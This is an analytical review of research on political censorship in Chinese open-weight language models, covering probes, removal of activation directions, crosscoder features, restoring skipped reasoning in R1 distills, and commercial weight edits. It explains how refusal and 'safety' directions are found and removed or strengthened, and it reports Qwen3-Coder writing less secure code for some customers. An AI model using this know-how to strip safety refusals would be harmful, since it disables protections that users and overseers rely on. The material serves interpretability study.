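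A fairer test would use matched questions about different governments, like Frank's pairs for Qwen. If the retrained model gave the Chinese government's explanation less space than the American government's in comparable cases, that would be evidence of a new slant. The original R1 would also have to answer the same questions, after reasoning, to show how much of the difference came from retraining.

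Perplexity's training data would help even more. The user deh40 asked the company to publish it in a post on the model's download page, *Perplexity should open source the dataset used for fine-tuning*, so that the public could judge its neutrality. A commenter argued in reply that fine-tuning on undisclosed data is worse than a content filter, because users can't see what the fine-tuning changed. With the 40,000 pairs, a reader could check whether the answers about Taiwan and Xinjiang explain the Chinese government's position as well as criticize it, and whether any answers contain the false claims about Qin Yongmin.

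## Evidence from inside the networks and from edited weights

Perplexity and Microsoft trained R1 on new answers to make it discuss banned subjects, so some facts in its replies may have come from those answers. Other researchers change a model's internal activity directly, without training it on anything new. If the model then describes the 1989 killings correctly, it must have learned about them in its original training.

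Researchers can put sensitive and ordinary questions to a model, average its activations (the numbers its layers compute) for each group, and take the difference:

v = average activations for sensitive questions − average activations for ordinary questions

This difference, v, is a direction in the model's activations. To remove it, researchers subtract the part of the activations that lies along v while the model processes the question and writes its answer. If the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and v pointed along the first axis, removal would leave (0, 4). Researchers can also strengthen a direction. Either change tests whether the direction affects the answers, because removing one that merely accompanies censorship would leave the answers unchanged.

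### Why perfect detection proves little

Greg Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* tested whether nine open-weight models distinguish politically sensitive questions from others, using 24 questions on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party and 24 matched questions on other subjects. For each layer he tried, Frank trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations. The probes sorted all 48 questions correctly at every one of these layers in all nine models.

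The probes' perfect accuracy does not establish that the models have a built-in detector for sensitive politics. When Frank trained probes on Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4 to tell questions about food from questions about technology, they were also right every time. He then shuffled the labels on the political questions, so that the two groups no longer meant anything, and probes on Qwen3-8B still reached 100 percent in all but the earliest layers.

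Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 4,096 activations, so a probe has 4,096 weights to adjust and only 48 questions to fit. With so many more weights than questions, it can fit almost any set of labels.

In a more informative test, Frank trained probes on five of six subjects and tested them on the sixth, for example training on Tibet, Xinjiang, Xi Jinping, Hong Kong and COVID and testing on Tiananmen. The probes scored between 73 and 100 percent across eight models, compared with about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when the labels were shuffled. The models' activations must therefore reflect something that the sensitive subjects have in common.

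It is less clear what the probes detect. The matched questions were about subjects unrelated to the Party, so a probe could pass by detecting Chinese politics in general. A stricter test would include harmless questions about China's political system, like those that Chinese assessments require models to answer. Some tests were also very small, with only two questions each on Hong Kong and COVID.

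Even a good score on new subjects isn't a sign of political control. Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft had no reason to train to protect the Chinese government, scored 99 percent at its best layer, compared with 93.8 percent for DeepSeek's 7B distilled model.

### Removing the direction from four models

Frank reports that GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek's 7B distilled model and Phi-4-mini gave accurate answers after he removed the political direction from them, but that Qwen3-8B invented events after the same change. Qwen3-8B replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, and the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation to criticize the Party, with Waterloo.

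The published counts for the three successful models are less impressive than that summary suggests. Frank pooled 32 answers from these models for each condition, and human coders classified each answer. For comparison, he also removed a "safety direction", which separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

| Type of answer | Before removal | Political direction removed | Safety direction removed |
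|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 | 14 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Invented or otherwise confabulated | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A gain of two accurate answers could easily be chance. Removing the safety direction produced about as many accurate or partly factual answers (25) as removing the political one (24). The three models had little censorship to remove. None refused any of Frank's 32 sensitive questions in English, and one was made by Microsoft. The result is stronger evidence that removal does little damage to these models than that it uncovers facts they were withholding.

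Qwen3-8B is a better test, because it refused 17 of 72 questions before any change. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, changed that number by at most two. When Frank derived the direction from Tiananmen questions alone, removing it cut refusals of those questions from nearly all to none. Removing a direction averaged over eight subjects only lowered the overall refusal rate from 23.6 percent to about 18 percent. This smaller drop is hard to reconcile with his statement that removal eliminated refusals in every model. The model may have partly separate directions for different subjects.

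Qwen3-8B's new answers were mostly useless. Frank says 72 percent contained a wrong event or date, but his breakdown lists 39 percent with a wrong event and 20 percent with a wrong date, so the 72 percent apparently also includes the 14 percent that were generic filler. Another 19 percent were garbled, and only 1 percent were accurate.

Frank concludes that the political direction in this model is entangled with the facts, so that removing the signal that a question was sensitive also removed the signal that it was about Tiananmen. This is plausible because the sensitive and ordinary questions differed in subject as well as in sensitivity. But the 96 answers came from edits of several strengths, and the strongest edits damage a model's writing. The failure therefore doesn't show that Qwen3-8B lacks the facts, and Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen3 models occasionally state them.

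### Recognizing a topic and handling it

Frank describes political control in three steps: the model detects the topic, a learned policy selects how to respond, and the model writes the answer. He calls the second step routing. Depending on the routing, the same recognized topic can lead to a refusal, a slogan or a factual answer. This would explain why GLM-Z1 answered questions in English that it refused in Chinese.

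Frank's cleanest example is Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. Its activations distinguish the sensitive questions, yet the model refused none of them in English and about 6 percent in Chinese. Frank infers that 01.AI never trained a political policy into the model. But these figures count only refusals, so Yi may still repeat official positions. He also left Yi out of his main results because of problems with the data.

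The stability of the political direction may be more informative than detection. Frank recalculated the direction many times from random selections of the questions and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Qwen3-8B the similarity stayed above 0.95 in the middle and later layers. It was between 0.58 and 0.83 in Phi-4 and between 0.55 and 0.80 in GLM-4, the two models with little official messaging. Political training might produce a more stable direction, though a handful of models is too few to establish that.

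Frank also asked whether political control relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary safety training, which matters because DeepSeek attributed some of R1's refusals to safety RL. In Qwen, DeepSeek, Phi and Yi, the political and safety directions were almost perpendicular. This is weak evidence of separate training, because two unrelated directions among thousands of activations are almost always close to perpendicular. In GLM-4, the similarity between the two directions reached 0.93 with one set of political questions but only 0.16 with a broader set. Removing Qwen3-8B's safety direction also weakened its political censorship, although 35 percent of answers were still political refusals. The two controls may therefore interact even where their directions differ.

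When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B, refusals fell only from five to four out of 48. He takes this as a sign that each company builds its controls differently. But separately trained networks use their activations differently, so a direction copied from one to another would probably fail even if both companies had used the same training examples.

### A political feature in Qwen3-8B

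A crosscoder gets around that problem by learning to translate between two models. Researchers run the same text through both models and train the crosscoder to break the activations down into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some features for each model and shared the rest between them. They didn't specify which differences the crosscoder should find.

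They first compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's status and the "debt trap" dispute over Chinese lending. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. The Communist Party feature appeared every time the researchers retrained the crosscoder, but the narrower ones appeared only some of the time.

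The search was only partly blind. The crosscoder received no list of topics, but the researchers then looked through its features for worrying ones and, because of earlier work by Rager and colleagues, expected to find political ones. Most features specific to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether the Chinese feature affects what Qwen writes by strengthening and weakening it on 30 prompts. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers for agreement with Party narratives and for coherence. Strengthening the feature increased agreement and weakening it reduced agreement, while the answers stayed coherent. The equivalent change in Llama had almost no effect. On a prompt about Tiananmen Square, the unmodified Qwen refused, the strengthened version wrote propaganda, and the weakened version gave a more truthful answer.

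Strengthening the feature on prompts about other countries made Qwen's output mention the Chinese Communist Party, even though the prompts had not asked about it. The feature is therefore specific to China rather than to propaganda in general.

This is the same model that replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor in Frank's experiment. A better-chosen direction evidently can loosen its controls without losing the subject of the question, so the entanglement may come more from Frank's direction than from the model. Coherent answers can still be inaccurate, though, and 30 prompts rated by one AI judge can't show how often the facts were right. When the researchers weakened a feature for copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the model produced recitations of protected texts, but they were mostly invented.

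Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar political feature when they compared GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. As its name indicates, the DeepSeek model builds on Qwen3-8B, so this isn't independent confirmation. Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model could both have the feature from Qwen's pretraining, or each could have acquired it in later training. They make no claim about where it came from.

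### Making R1's distilled models reason again

The origin of one direction in R1's distilled models is easier to date. In *Steering the CensorShip*, Hannah Cyberey and David Evans looked for a direction that makes a model skip its reasoning. Right after the marker that opens the reasoning section, the model either closes the section or starts writing in it. The probabilities of these two continuations show how strongly a question suppresses the reasoning, so no one has to judge the answers.

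In the distilled Qwen 7B model, politically sensitive questions activated this direction most on average, followed by harmful requests and then harmless ones. Weakening the direction made the model more likely to reason, and strengthening it made the model more likely to stop.

With its reasoning restored, the model also answered differently. It explained why Tiananmen is a taboo subject in China and mentioned government censorship and political suppression. The change Cyberey and Evans made could not have supplied those facts, and they conclude that the model already contained information about subjects it had refused to discuss.

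Their Taiwan example should be read with more caution. The unmodified model skipped its reasoning and defended the One-China principle. After a moderate change it acknowledged that the question was complex, and after a much stronger one it recognized Taiwan as an independent nation. That last answer isn't necessarily what the model would have written without political training, because pushing a direction far enough can also create a new slant.

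The link between sensitive subjects and skipped reasoning must have come from DeepSeek's SFT data, because Alibaba's original models had no reasoning section to skip. Alibaba's training could already have taught the models to recognize those subjects.

### What the makers of edited Qwen models report

Changes to activations last only while the software applies them. Several companies have instead altered the weights permanently and released the results. Interpretic AI and Hirundo published the following figures for their own edited models in October 2026:

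| Company | Model | Questions | Censored or slanted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 98 (86.7%) | 4 (3.5%) |
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Hirundo's CCPC-500 benchmark | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder-30B | The same benchmark | 46.6% | 4.0% |

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports the figures for Qwen3.8 and Qwen3-Coder, which had not been replicated as of 1 November. Luria (2026) gives Hirundo's figures for Qwen3.6 in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*.

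Drops this large can't be chance, but what they mean depends on the judges, and Interpretic hasn't named the ones it used. The company describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has released no paper or code. It also warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. Frank's experiment shows the risk, since a judge looking only for refusals and slogans might pass an answer that confuses Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. Ko found bias on Taiwan in edited models, which is another reason to check the content of the new answers.

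Hirundo uses further training to make a model forget a behavior, a method it calls behavioral unlearning. Its results therefore resemble R1-1776's more than Frank's, and as with R1-1776, it is unclear whether the model recovered facts or learned them during the further training.

Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) describes removing the weights responsible for the restrictions, as the company had earlier done with R1. The company says the edited models respond about as often as Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small on its internal test, while still refusing harmful requests. That would fit Frank's finding that political and safety directions are largely separate in Qwen.

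But Multiverse Computing also put the models through an extensive "healing process", which in model compression usually means further training. Most ability scores changed little, though GLM 5.1 lost four points on TerminalBench and gained more than four on LiveCodeBench, both programming tests. Removing weights alone wouldn't easily explain a gain of that size, so the healing may have changed more than the political answers.

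### Side effects in code and in derived models

Hirundo also reports that its edit changed how Qwen3-Coder writes programs. Hirundo had the original model build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer named in the instructions. Off-the-shelf attacks broke into 70 percent of the apps for an American defense contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group exposed users' private data to other users, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. After the edit, neither difference was statistically significant.

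Luria presents this as proof that the weakness is in the weights, but Hirundo had already shown that by running the downloaded model, where no service filter could affect the code. The edit adds a possible connection between political training and programming, though unlearning can change many behaviors at once. Hirundo also chose the task with the clearest gap from a small trial of 11 tasks, and one other comparison still showed a significant gap after the edit. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study can't determine whether anyone put the weakness there on purpose.

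Qwen's political behavior may also persist in models that other companies build from it. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) describes Hirundo's tests of decision models, small models that judge which requests an AI system should handle. On a 100-point scale of how much a request should be restricted, Perplexity's model rated requests about China 16 points higher than matching requests about other places. The gap was 15.8 points for Cloudflare's model and almost zero for OpenAI's.

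Hirundo attributes the bias to Qwen because a small update to the Qwen part of 17 models reduced it by 46 to 82 percent. But the update could instead have offset a bias from the companies' own data. Google's decision model also had a gap of 5.1 points. Still, Qwen is the most likely common source because models from several American companies have similar biases. If so, the bias survived further training for an unrelated purpose. Whether this is evidence that the bias began in pretraining depends partly on whether the companies started from Qwen's base models or its chat models.

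### The base models nobody has edited

Frank argues that post-training adds routing to knowledge the model already has. His experiments fit that view, but he removed directions only from finished models. As with the retrained versions of R1, his success doesn't show which stage of training introduced the controls.

Comparing a Chinese base model with its own chat version would help show where the controls enter training. Jiralerspong and Bricken say their crosscoder can work poorly for such comparisons, so it is poorly suited to this question. The activation-matching study of Qwen2.5 compared the two versions and found a modest political difference, but it didn't test whether altering that difference changes the model's answers.

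A combined experiment could find the political direction in a Qwen chat model and strengthen it in the base model that Alibaba started from. The two models' activations should be similar enough for the direction to keep much of its meaning, unlike a direction copied from Qwen to GLM. If the base model then continued an encyclopedia entry on Taiwan with Party slogans, pretraining had probably linked the subject to the official position. If the base model continued the entry normally while the chat model produced slogans, post-training would be the more likely source.
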